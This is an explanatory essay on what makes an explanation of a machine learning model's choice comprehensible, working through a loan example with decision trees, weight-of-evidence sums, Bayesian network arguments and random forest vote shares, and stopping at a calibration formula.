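# What counts as a human-comprehensible explanation of a machine learning model's choice

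## What an explanation of a model's choice has to do

An explanation of a machine learning model's choice is an account of why the model gave the answer it did in one particular case, such as why it marked an email as spam or rated a borrower a bad risk. A model is a rule that turns a description of a case into a prediction or a choice. A program produces the rule by adjusting it until its answers agree well with past cases, and the resulting rule can be accurate without resembling anything a person would offer as a reason.

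Researchers have tried for decades to extract reasons from such rules, but they have not always meant the same thing by this. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers called models "interpretable" on several grounds, often without defining the word. So it helps to start with one small case and work out what an explanation of it would have to do.

### One applicant, one tree

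Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose chance of default (failing to repay) exceeds 30%. An applicant missed a payment last year, has high debt and has a stable income. Each of these three facts is a feature, meaning one item in the description of a case. Real credit-scoring models use similar features. Lipton lists the debt ratio, the number of late payments and the average age of accounts among those used by FICO, an American credit-scoring company.

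A decision tree is the easiest model to picture. It is a series of tests, usually on one feature each. The result of each test determines the next, until the path ends at a "leaf" that holds a prediction. The learning program picks each test to separate defaulters from repayers as far as possible. Here is a tree for the lender, with invented figures. Each percentage is the share of past borrowers at that leaf who defaulted.

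| Missed a payment? | High debt? | Stable income? | Chance of default | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | not tested | not tested | 8% | approve |
| Yes | No | not tested | 20% | approve |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 40% | refuse |
| Yes | Yes | No | 70% | refuse |

The applicant falls in the third row. A clerk could work this out by hand, and could also tell the applicant that with lower debt the figure would have dropped to 20% and the loan would have been approved.

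Small trees miss patterns that bigger models capture. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) notes that one-feature tests are easy to read but may need a deeper tree, or many trees, to capture complex relationships. An ensemble combines the outputs of many smaller models. The best-known kind is the random forest, which grows each tree on a random sample of the data with random choices of features. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and stores what it has learned in the weights, of which it may have billions.

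### Access is not understanding

Suppose the lender's model is a large neural network, and the lender publishes every weight. The applicant could rerun the calculation and reproduce the refusal exactly, but still not understand why the model refused them. Sheh and Monteath (2018) give an extreme example in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, where one "explains" any program on an ordinary computer by printing out the contents of its memory at every instruction. The printout would be accurate, but almost nobody could use it.

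The philosopher Kathleen Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a system contains all the information that produces its output, but not always in the form of reasons that a person, however skilled, can understand. Creel also distinguishes between access to the algorithm, to the way the code carries it out, and to what happened on a particular run with particular data and hardware. The applicant may care most about the run. If the lender's file held an out-of-date income figure, the refusal could be a mistake even if the algorithm and the code were both correct.

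Trees can fail too. Sheh and Monteath give an example with two features, x and y, where the right boundary between the two answers is the line y = x. In lending terms, this would mean that people default exactly when their debt exceeds their annual income. That rule fits in one short sentence, and on a chart with income along the bottom and debt up the side, its boundary is a diagonal line.

An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so each cut runs parallel to an axis, and the tree can only approximate a diagonal boundary with what Murthy and colleagues (1994), in *A System for Induction of Oblique Decision Trees*, called a "staircase-like structure". A close approximation takes many leaves. Suppose incomes and debts are independent and spread evenly from $0 to $100,000, and the tree cuts income into n equal bands, each with one debt limit set at the band's midpoint. In each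 band, the tree misclassifies the applicants who fall in two small triangles between the step and the diagonal. Over all the bands, these triangles contain 1/(4n) of the applicants. With 25 bands, the tree has 50 leaves and gets 1% of applicants wrong. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 250 bands and 500 leaves.

An applicant in the 25-band tree earns $43,000 and owes $42,500. They fall in the band from $40,000 to $44,000, where the debt limit is $42,000, so the lender turns them down even though they owe less than they earn. Their path through the tree need not take more than six tests, and it is exactly what the model computed, but it never compares debt with income, which is the idea behind the whole model. Sheh and Monteath conclude that such rules are as informative to a person as the weights of a neural network. They are right that the concept is missing, but their conclusion seems a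 bit strong, since this applicant can at least see that owing $500 less would have been enough.

Allowing tests on combinations of features fixes this. Murthy and colleagues built such trees, called oblique trees, and found them smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. A single test, "debt minus income is above zero", replaces the entire staircase. This helps everyone when a test combines two features in the same currency, but when each test has thirty features with thirty odd-looking weights, the reader again has to make sense of weighted sums.

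### The claim that trees are easier to inspect

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) contains a well-known early statement of the view that some families of model are more open to inspection than others. It describes a hypothetical bank that uses an algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and when someone tests the algorithm on ten apparently equally qualified applicants, it accepts the white ones and rejects the black ones.

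If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, they write, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it made a particular choice. A learner that uses decision trees or Bayesian networks is "much more transparent to programmer inspection". (A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table giving the probabilities for each variable under every combination of values of the variables that point to it.) An auditor of such a system might discover that it relies on the addresses of applicants who were born or used to live in mostly poor areas. The system is transparent here to a programmer or an auditor, and the rejected applicant might still not understand it.

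In August 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, quoted the claim in a post, *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, and raised doubts about it. MIRI argued that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept need not be any clearer than a large neural network. It also said that 200 logical rules might be easier to follow than a Bayesian network of 200 nodes, but asked whether that would still be true with 100,000 of each. Finally, it asked how much of the transparency comes from the model itself and how much from the interface through which people look at it.

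MIRI had suggested that one can at least query a Bayesian network for what it "believes" about X. In a forum thread about the post, one commenter objected that this works only if some node corresponds to what we mean by X and we know which node it is. Another replied that these networks can answer many questions that match no single node, such as the probability of A given B. That is true, but the person asking still has to understand what A and B stand for. A third doubted that transparency helps at all once a system is complex enough, and instead suggested designs whose results are easy to check.

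*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) later reported an online study in which participants had to work out a model's output for a given input, and then what would happen if the input changed slightly. Participants could follow decision trees and logistic regression (a weighted sum of features, converted to a probability) better than neural networks, which fits the folk view. The study covered only certain models, displays and data, and did not include Bayesian networks. According to the paper, a small neural network may also be easier to follow than a very large tree.

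Lipton had gone further and denied that trees, rule lists or linear models are interpretable in themselves, because any of them can grow too big to take in. Practice seems to support him. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa et al., 2026) caps the depth of its decision trees so that a person can still inspect the whole tree. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) rates a forest of 100 decision trees as hard to follow, because nobody can keep track of decisions spread over so many. So Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim looks right for small models that use features people recognize, and it gets weaker as models grow or their features become harder to recognize.

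### Faithful, comprehensible, compelling

Three terms distinguish the ways the cases so far go wrong. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what made the model choose as it did. It is comprehensible if it lets a person predict, check or correct the model's choices. It is compelling if it persuades its audience, whether or not it is faithful or correct.

The printout of weights is faithful but not comprehensible, whereas the bank could give an explanation that is compelling but not faithful. It could tell rejected applicants that their debt was too high when the algorithm in fact relied on their old addresses. If people from poor areas also tend to have more debt, this explanation will fit most of the refusals, and most people who hear it will accept it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) showed in a user study that misleading explanations can lead even domain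 experts to trust a problematic model. They stress that an explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still hide its biases.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which calls compelling explanations "plausible", describes a hypothetical system that highlights the parts of a text that supposedly drove its answer. The system actually highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with this system because the silly-looking highlights warn them of errors. In that sense the highlights are comprehensible to a degree, since they help a person check the model, but they are completely false as a description of how the model works.

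An explanation can also be faithful and comprehensible without being convincing. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) retells the case of a model that predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model added up separate contributions from each feature and from some pairs of features, so doctors could look at them one at a time. One contribution showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. Physicians would rightly reject this as a medical claim, since asthma patients had probably died less often because they got faster and more aggressive treatment. The explanation accurately described a model that had learned something dangerous. Because it was unconvincing, someone could find the fault and set the asthma term to zero.

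Of the three properties, faithfulness is the hardest to check. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge it by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also propose measuring how faithful an explanation is for particular models and inputs, instead of demanding perfect faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this measurement as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

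Sheh and Monteath think that not everyone needs a faithful explanation. If a service robot surprises its user, an explanation that the user can accept and that fits the robot's usual behavior may serve better than the true one. An investigation into a fault or a breach of the law needs the true explanation. Someone refused a loan may need either kind, and usually can't tell which they have received.

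### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. A central finding is that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. Miller calls the alternative the foil, and people often leave it unstated.

The answer depends on the foil, which is what the choice is compared with. If an applicant asks why the lender refused the loan rather than approved it, the answer is the combination of a missed payment and high debt. If the applicant asks why a sister who also missed a payment was approved, the answer is that the sister's debt is low. The tree can't be used to explain why the lender refused the loan rather than offered a smaller one, because its only outputs are approve and refuse.

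Contrast also makes the explainer's job easier. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, cite an argument by the philosopher Peter Lipton (not Zachary Lipton, who wrote *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*) that the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. Mittelstadt and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, report that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that explanations must be contrastive and thinks that traditional theories could handle them even if they were. This dispute matters little to the applicant, who has a foil in mind either way.

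Miller's survey also reports that people expect an explanation to give one or two causes, which they pick with known biases from a possibly endless number, and that they find causes more satisfying than probabilities. If a lender tells an applicant that 40 percent of borrowers like them default, that may be true, but the applicant will want to know what it is about those borrowers that leads to default.

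### Short or accurate

This preference for one or two causes leads to what Weld and Bansal call the "central tension between a concise explanation and an accurate one", which appears even in the four-row tree. "You missed a payment" is short and true, but it misleads, because people who missed a payment and have low debt get their loans. "You missed a payment and your debt is high" is enough to account for the refusal, but it leaves out the stable income, which lowered the figure from 70% to 40% in the applicant's favor. An applicant who isn't told this might wrongly conclude that a steady job doesn't matter to the lender.

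An explanation can cover everything in a model with four rows, but not in one with a hundred deep trees, so whoever writes it has to choose what to leave out. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such an explanation approximates the model's real process, so it loses information and will be wrong on some inputs. People may not mind. Weld and Bansal cite work by psychologist Tania Lombrozo in which people preferred an explanation with a single clause to one that joined several, even when the longer one was more probable. Weld and Bansal ask whether an explanation should persuade people to accept the computer's conclusion or teach them what is most likely true. They propose letting users ask for more detail until satisfied. This helps, but people who are easily satisfied will stop early.

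Two questions remain open. We can count how many of a forest's trees voted to refuse, and a lender who weighs evidence can report how far each fact moved the chance of default. Both reports consist of numbers, so what makes one a rationale and the other only a tally? The second question is whether there is always a chain of reasoning behind a model's good choice that is true to the model, that a person can follow, and that convinces for that reason.

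## Explaining a choice by weighing evidence for and against

Doctors often start from how common a disease is, then ask how much each symptom raises or lowers the chance that the patient has it. A lender can explain a refusal in the same way. Statisticians have an exact measure of this effect, called the weight of evidence. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, trace it to an 1878 essay by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and credit the mathematician I. J. Good with popularizing it from 1950. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, attribute some of the early results about it to Good and Alan Turing.

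### From Bayes' rule to a sum

Let h be the hypothesis that an applicant will default, h′ the hypothesis that they will repay, and e a piece of evidence, such as a missed payment. P(h | e) means the probability of h given e. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each hypothesis once the evidence is in:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

P(h′ | e) = P(e | h′) × P(h′) / P(e)

Dividing the first line by the second gets rid of P(e):

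P(h | e) / P(h′ | e) = [P(h) / P(h′)] × [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

The left side is the posterior odds, meaning the odds of default against repayment after seeing the evidence. The first bracket on the right is the prior odds, which come from the base rate (how common default is among borrowers in general). The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, or how many times likelier the evidence is among defaulters than among repayers. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

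posterior log odds = prior log odds + weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. It is positive when the evidence favors default, negative when it favors repayment, and zero when the evidence is equally common in both groups.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues report that Good also showed the weight of evidence is the only measure, up to a constant, that meets three conditions. The measure must depend only on P(e | h) and P(e | h′), determine the posterior probability once we know the prior, and add up over separate pieces of evidence.

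### The loan as a sum

Suppose 10% of the lender's past borrowers defaulted, so the prior odds of default are 1 to 9. The table gives invented figures for how common each of the applicant's three facts is among defaulters and among repayers. For now, we assume the facts are independent within each group, so knowing one fact about a borrower in that group doesn't help you predict the other two.

| | Share of defaulters | Share of repayers | Likelihood ratio | Weight (natural log) | Chance of default so far |
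|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | | | (odds 1 to 9) | −2.197 | 10% |
| Missed a payment | 40% | 10% | 4 | +1.386 | 31% |
| High debt | 60% | 20% | 3 | +1.099 | 57% |
| Stable income | 40% | 80% | 1/2 | −0.693 | 40% |

The three ratios multiply to 6. Six times 1/9 is 2/3, so the odds of default are 2 to 3 and the probability is 40%. The lender's limit is 30%, so the lender refuses the loan. In logarithms, the weight column adds up to −0.405, the logarithm of 2/3. This is above the limit, because a probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7, or −0.847 in logarithms.

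The weights use logarithms because a factor's effect in percentage points depends on the order in which the lender considers the evidence. In the table, high debt raises the chance of default by 26 points, from 31% to 57%. If the lender had looked at debt first, it would have raised the chance by only 15 points, from 10% to 25%, but its weight would still have been 1.099.

As with the tree, lower debt would have got the loan approved. Low debt is half as common among defaulters (40%) as among repayers (80%), so the ratio of 3 becomes 1/2 and the odds go back to 1 to 9.

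### When two facts overlap

The reasoning here depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is probably false. People often miss payments because they have a lot of debt, so someone who already knows about the missed payment learns less from the debt.

Suppose 30% of defaulters and 5% of repayers have both a missed payment and high debt. Together, the two facts then have a ratio of 6, rather than the 12 we got by multiplying 4 by 3. If stable income is still independent of both, the total ratio is 3, the odds of default are 3 to 9, and the chance of default is 25%, so the lender grants the loan. If the lender assumed that missed payments and high debt were independent, it would count some of the same evidence twice and reject an applicant who meets its own standard.

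Fixing the total makes it difficult to divide the credit. When evidence overlaps, the second item gets the weight it adds once the first is known. Among people who missed a payment, 75% of defaulters and 50% of repayers have high debt, so the debt adds a ratio of 1.5. In the other order, among people with high debt, 50% of defaulters and 25% of repayers missed a payment, so the missed payment adds a ratio of 2.

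| Which fact comes first | Ratio for missed payment | Ratio for high debt | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 4 | 1.5 | 6 |
| High debt | 2 | 3 | 6 |

The total is the same in both rows, but the main reason for the applicant's risk is the missed payment in one and the debt in the other. The lender can't tell from its records which row is right. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues acknowledge that order can change the weights. They suggest basing the order on what is known about which features are independent or, failing that, choosing it at random or by the size of the weights. A random order seems hard to defend to applicants, because two people with identical files could hear different main reasons. Averaging over all orders, the idea behind Shapley values, at least treats them alike. The simplest fix here is to report the two facts as a single item with a ratio of 6.

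### Keeping the evidence apart from the decision

An explanation like this is more dispassionate than "we refused you because you missed a payment and have high debt." It starts with the base rate, which even experts tend to neglect. Someone who hears only that the facts have a likelihood ratio of 6 may unknowingly start from even odds and conclude that the applicant has an 86% chance of defaulting. If the facts are independent, the actual figure is 40%.

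It also includes the evidence against the conclusion, so the stable income appears in the table even though the lender refused. In an earlier paper, *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) trained a model to classify breast tumors and collected its 30 features into 10 groups. In one case the model predicted a malignant tumor because concavity and compactness outweighed the base rate and the radius and area of the cells, which were all slight evidence against malignancy. A doctor who sees the whole list knows what to check. A list of only the supporting features might be more persuasive, but it would hide how much the prediction depends on those two measurements.

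Finally, the probability is separate from the threshold that turns it into a decision. Suppose the lender earns $3,000 on a repaid loan and loses $7,000 on a default. It breaks even when the chance of default is 30%. A lender that loses less on each default could accept the same applicant on the same evidence. So the applicant can dispute the evidence ("that payment wasn't late") and the policy ("30% is too strict") separately.

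The numbers can still be wrong. The lender that wrongly assumed independence could print an equally dispassionate table that was perfectly faithful to its model. But its total ratio was 6, when people for whom those three facts are true are only three times as common among defaulters as among repayers. Noé and colleagues point out that a likelihood ratio computed by a model counts as a weight of evidence only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the real frequencies.

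### From two answers to many

Medicine had tools of this kind long before the recent interest in explaining machine learning. *Statistical and Knowledge-Based Approaches to Clinical Decision-Support Systems* (Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones, 1984) applied probabilistic diagnosis to gastroenterology, in a line of work that showed doctors the weights for and against a diagnosis. In the same field, *Taking a calculated risk* (Spiegelhalter, Crean and colleagues) derived an index that assesses the chance that a patient has an ulcer from the answers to 14 simple questions, few enough to fit on a single sheet of paper.

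Many current models choose among hundreds of answers using thousands of features, and a single list of weights would be useless there. It is not much help to learn how strongly a fever favors flu over every other disease combined. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues deal with this by ruling out answers in stages. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with all the possible answers, and pick a subset that contains the one the model chose.
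2. Work out the prior log odds of that subset against the remaining answers.
3. Go through the features, or groups of related features, and compute the weight each one adds given those before it.
4. Show the user the prior, the weights and their total, and rule out the answers outside the subset.
5. Repeat with the smaller set until only the model's answer is left.

In their example, the first stage explains why the model favored viral diseases over bacterial ones, and the second explains why it chose flu over the other viral diseases. If the answers have no natural groups, the algorithm looks for a subset that the evidence strongly favors and that contains roughly half of the remaining answers. Narrowing 1,000 answers to one this way takes about ten stages. In *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)*, Alshehri, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2024) have since used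 the same weights to explain a program's guesses about someone's goal, for example in a puzzle game.

The algorithm can keep each stage short by showing only the largest weights. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues mention Good's rule of thumb of showing weights above 2 or below −2. In the loan example, none of the applicant's three facts reaches 2, so the explanation would be empty, even though together they raise the chance of default from 10% to 40%. A cutoff applied to each fact separately will miss modest facts that together decide a case.

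### Ten practitioners try it

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested a tool built on this algorithm with ten machine learning practitioners picked at random from 41 survey respondents. The participants had between 1 and 20 years of experience. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their familiarity with log-odds ratios at 3.2 on average and with the weight of evidence at 0.9.

After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, the participants used the tool on a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories, such as "Business" and "Lifestyle", using 59 features of each article. They thought aloud while answering questions about what had contributed to a prediction and why the forest had not chosen certain other categories. The researchers checked their answers against an answer key.

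Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities. On average, participants spent a third of their tutorial time on that topic, and most of them ignored the priors or used them incorrectly. They still managed to answer questions in the main study for which the priors mattered. The researchers suggest that participants may have picked up the information indirectly, for instance from the class probabilities on the display. Some participants also confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, which led two of them to wrong answers.

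Participants did better with the explanations in stages, and seven of the ten answered questions about them accurately. One compared the stages to a "story of how the prediction was made". Participants had no clear preference between grouped and individual features, and all switched between the two. Those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give better answers.

This is encouraging, but ten people are too few for statistics, as the researchers say, and a rejected applicant won't sit through a 40-minute tutorial. If people who work with these models find base rates hard, other people may not understand them, even though base rates do more than any other part of the explanation to prevent a mistake.

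The study is evidence that people can follow these explanations, but not that the explanations were faithful to the forest, and a bigger sample would not change that. Participants got marks for reading the charts correctly, for example by naming a feature with a large positive weight. Someone who correctly read a chart that misdescribed the forest would have got full marks.

### Chains of argument in a Bayesian network

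A Bayesian network records which facts depend on which, so it can avoid counting overlapping evidence twice. But its calculations follow many paths, in both directions between causes and effects, and the final probability doesn't show which paths they followed. In *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, Sevilla (2021) proposes extracting these paths and describing them in sentences.

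The example is a small teaching network about lung disease. A patient has an abnormal X-ray, which is evidence of tuberculosis or lung cancer. The patient doesn't have tuberculosis, so the X-ray is evidence of cancer. Sevilla calls such a chain an argument and measures its strength in log odds, like the weight of evidence. This argument has a strength of 2.98, which corresponds to a ratio of about 20.

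The method finds the strength by moving along the chain one table at a time. At each step, it combines the evidence so far with the network's table for the variables involved to work out what the two together imply for the next variable. It then divides the result by what the table alone would imply, which leaves only the change due to the evidence.

The method also needs a rule for whether to present two arguments separately or together. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) call arguments independent if multiplying their separate effects gives their combined effect. In their example of arguments that fail this test, A and B are each decided by a fair coin toss, and C is true if both are true and false otherwise. The odds of C start at 1 to 3. Learning that A is true multiplies the odds by 3, and so does learning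 that B is true. Treating these as separate arguments would give odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, but C is certain when both are true. A and B therefore have a stronger combined effect than multiplying their separate effects would give, while the applicant's missed payment and high debt had a weaker one.

The method allows small departures from independence because they don't matter much to a reader. In Sevilla's example, bronchitis can point to shortness of breath by two routes. Separating the routes changes the log odds by less than 0.03, so the method may present them as two arguments. Treating the applicant's missed payment and debt as separate changes the log odds by 0.69, so the method would keep them together if the threshold were strict enough.

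Different scales can describe the same strength of evidence in conflicting words. Sevilla and colleagues use "strongly" for any change in log odds between 1 and 10, so the applicant's high debt, at 1.099, would make default "strongly" more likely. On the scale in the tutorial that Alvarez-Melis and colleagues gave their participants, any weight below 1.15 is "not worth mentioning". An applicant would get opposite impressions of the same number depending on the scale, which is a good reason to print the number next to the word.

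Fluent sentences can also make errors hard to notice. Sevilla's paper introduces a patient who does not have bronchitis, yet in the sample explanation that follows, the patient does. This is presumably a slip in writing the example, but the explanation reads just as smoothly with the error.

Even when a model works in probabilities throughout, an explanation of it in sentences may not be faithful. Sevilla and colleagues compared the probabilities implied by the arguments with those from a standard inference algorithm, on seven networks of 5 to 37 variables. The two sets of probabilities agreed closely in ranking, with correlations of 0.92 or more. But the average error was between 7 and 14 percentage points, and the arguments tended to overstate the strength of the evidence. An error of 7 points could turn the applicant's 25% into 32%, and the explanation would then support a refusal that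 the model never made.

Sevilla and colleagues tested the arguments on 25 people from computer science and engineering, then dropped four who had misunderstood the task or rushed it. Participants rated whether each explanation helped them understand the update. The arguments averaged 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.15 for an existing method and 3.24 for a bare statement of the change in probability. These ratings reflect people's own impressions of their understanding, on a tiny network, and some participants complained of too much detail. The method also becomes slow on larger networks, and Sevilla and colleagues recommend it for networks of around 20 variables, so it doesn't resolve MIRI's worry about networks with hundreds of nodes.

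### Weights estimated from outside

Explaining a choice by weighing evidence works best for models that already calculate with probabilities. The lender's model in the loan table is a naive Bayes model, which multiplies likelihood ratios as if the features were independent. It uses the weights to reach its answer, so showing them is a faithful explanation of what it did.

Logistic regression adds up weighted features to get the posterior log odds, and subtracting the prior log odds leaves the total weight of evidence. Dividing that total among the features is harder. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues explain that it requires an extra assumption, such as that the features are independent within each group, because the model never learns how common each feature is among defaulters.

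Random forests and neural networks generally don't compute likelihood ratios. For these, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues propose fitting a second model. They run the original model on many inputs, record its answers, and estimate how common each feature is among the inputs that got each answer. They use the model's answers instead of the true outcomes, which makes sense because the aim is to explain the model.

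But a feature can be common among refusals without having caused any of them. Suppose the algorithm at Bostrom and Yudkowsky's hypothetical bank uses only old addresses, and 60% of the people it refuses have high debt, compared with 20% of those it approves. The second model will then give high debt a ratio of 3 in favor of refusal, even though the bank would still refuse the same people if they paid off their debts.

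The order of the features also matters here. If the second model takes the address first, the address determines the answer and the debt adds nothing. If it takes the debt first, the debt keeps its ratio of 3. If it treats the features as independent, which Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest when a fuller estimate isn't feasible, the debt counts as evidence in either order. The list of weights alone doesn't reveal this, but an auditor could detect it by changing the debt in an application and running the algorithm again.

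Alvarez-Melis and colleagues tested how accurately a second model can recover the weights, and found that the estimates improved with more data and got gradually worse with more features. But both models in the test were naive Bayes, so the second model already had the right form. They point out that the test does not measure the error caused by using the wrong form. That error would be the main concern with a random forest.

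*Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) uses the weight of evidence differently, to check other explanations. It examines LIME and SHAP, two popular methods that score how much each feature mattered to a prediction. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's behavior near the case in question, and SHAP is based on Shapley values. Both can give different scores on different runs, so Conti and colleagues run them many times and assess how strongly the runs support a claim such as "these two features are the relevant ones".

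Before any runs, each feature is assumed equally likely to be relevant or irrelevant, so a claim that names two features has a probability of 1/4, or odds of 1 to 3. If 40 out of 50 runs pick exactly those two features, the odds rise to 4 to 1. The odds have grown by a factor of 12, and the weight of evidence is the natural log of that factor, about 2.5. If all 50 runs pick them, the weight is infinite.

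One experiment used a random forest that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. It examined the claim, taken from historical analyses, that sex and ticket class mattered most. Over 50 passengers, LIME's explanations supported the claim every time for 27 and to some degree for the other 23. SHAP's explanations supported it completely for 23 and never for 27. Conti and colleagues take the disagreement as a sign that other features, such as age, mattered more for some passengers. That seems plausible, since a claim about passengers in general needn't hold for each one.

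A second experiment comes closer to testing faithfulness. Conti and colleagues created a dataset with three informative features and seven noisy mixtures of those three, and trained a random forest on it. When there was little noise, LIME's scores agreed better with the forest's own ranking of features than with the three informative ones. A faithful explanation should do this, because the forest was relying on the mixtures. At moderate noise, LIME's scores agreed better with the three informative features than with the forest's ranking. An expert who knew the data would find such an explanation excellent, even though it misdescribed the model. Conti and colleagues suspect that LIME was sampling too wide a neighborhood around each case.

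They could notice this only because they could compare against the forest's own ranking. Without such a reference, they test a method against its own average result. They prove that the weight grows without limit as the runs become more alike, so a method that picked the same wrong features every time would get an infinite score.

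## What the vote count of an ensemble says

A random forest can lead a lender to refuse an applicant without computing any weights of evidence. Each tree picks an answer, and the program counts the picks. The fraction of trees that pick a class can be close to the true probability of that class or far from it, depending on how the program grew the trees. If 200 of 500 trees pick "will default", the applicant's chance of default may not be 40%. Researchers still use the fraction as the probability, as *Generating health variables for a synthetic population of Santa Catarina, Brazil* (2026) does.

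### From past borrowers to a tally

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced random forests in 2001, and Shaker and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Random Forest Calibration*, lay out the steps. For a lender with records of 10,000 past borrowers and 15 features, they would look like this:

1. Draw 10,000 records at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some borrowers turn up several times, and about 37% don't turn up at all.
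2. Grow a decision tree on this sample. At each split, pick a few features at random, say four of the 15, and use whichever test on those four best separates defaulters from repayers.
3. Stop when every leaf contains only defaulters or only repayers, or earlier if the lender has set a limit, such as a maximum depth.
4. Repeat until there are 500 trees, each with its own sample and its own random choices of features.
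5. Send the new applicant down every tree. Each tree votes for the more common outcome among the past borrowers in the leaf where the applicant ends up.
6. Count the votes.

The random choices are there to make the trees differ. A single deep tree fits many chance patterns in its training sample, but when hundreds of different trees vote, many of the resulting errors cancel out.

There is also a way to combine the trees without voting. Let p_t(x) be the share of defaulters in the leaf that applicant x reaches in tree t, and let T be the number of trees. Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, give both formulas:

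vote share = [round(p_1(x)) + … + round(p_T(x))] / T

average leaf frequency = [p_1(x) + … + p_T(x)] / T

Rounding turns a share above one half into 1 and a share below one half into 0. If every leaf contains only one kind of borrower, every share is already 0 or 1, so the formulas agree. Otherwise they can differ a lot, so anyone who reads "40%" off a forest needs to know which formula produced it. The default forests that Shaker and Hüllermeier tested, built with the scikit-learn library, average the leaf frequencies.

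### One applicant, four tallies

Suppose the applicant's true chance of default is 40%. In each tree, the applicant reaches a leaf of past borrowers who have the same chance of default and were drawn independently for that tree. Only the number of borrowers per leaf varies in this table.

| Past borrowers in each leaf | Chance that a tree votes "default" | Expected votes out of 500 | Expected average leaf frequency |
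|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 200 | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 159 | 40% |
| 25 | 15% | 77 | 40% |
| 101 | 2% | 10 | 40% |

With one borrower per leaf, each tree votes "default" whenever that borrower defaulted, which happens 40% of the time. With five, a tree needs at least three defaulters to vote "default". In very large leaves the share of defaulters approaches 40%, which is below half, so every tree votes "will repay" and the tally for default is 0 of 500. The tally therefore becomes a worse estimate of the probability as each tree's own estimate improves. A lender who read the tally as a probability and applied the 30% limit would refuse this applicant in the first two rows and approve them in the last two.

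The first row also makes the tally look more reliable than it is, because real trees all draw on the same records. If the lender has only ten past borrowers like this applicant and six of them happened to default, one-borrower leaves will give a tally of around 300. Growing more trees will only bring the share of votes for default closer to 60%.

### Right answers from wrong probabilities

Olson and Wyner show the problem in a simulation of 1,000 cases with 50 features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1. Only the first feature affected the answer. The chance of a "yes" was 0.3 when that feature was negative and 0.7 otherwise. The lowest possible error rate is therefore 0.3, because even someone who knew these probabilities and always guessed the likelier answer would be wrong 30% of the time.

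They then grew two forests, testing one random feature at each split in the first and 30 in the second. Both reached the best possible error rate, but only the second forest's vote shares centered on 0.3 and 0.7, as they should. The first forest's shares bunched towards 0.5.

This happened because a tree that tries one random feature will usually split on one of the 49 useless ones. Its leaves then mix cases from both halves of the data. If a quarter of the cases in a leaf come from the wrong half, the expected share of "yes" falls from 0.7 to 0.6 (three quarters of 0.7 plus one quarter of 0.3). The answer is still "yes", so the error rate doesn't change. Olson and Wyner point out that a forest of 500 trees is right as long as 251 of them are.

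Trees that are too similar cause the opposite problem. Suppose every tree in this simulation made only one split, on the first feature. Each leaf would hold about 500 cases, and about 70% of those on the positive side would be "yes". That is an excellent estimate, but every tree would round it up to a "yes" vote, so the tally would be 500 to 0. When the members of an ensemble are highly correlated, nearly all of them vote the same way, so the share goes to 0 or 1.

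This matters in practice because people usually tune a forest for accuracy. On a real dataset of DNA sequences, Olson and Wyner found that the error rate hardly changed once the forest tried more than four features per split, but the error in the probabilities kept falling until it tried about 30. Someone who stopped at four would have had a probability error of about 0.22 instead of 0.1.

Rare outcomes make small differences in the tally more important. When few borrowers default, it is common to train the forest on all the defaulters and only a small sample of the repayers, then correct the result. If the forest reports p_s and its training data included a fraction β of the repayers, the usual correction is

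p = β × p_s / (β × p_s − p_s + 1)

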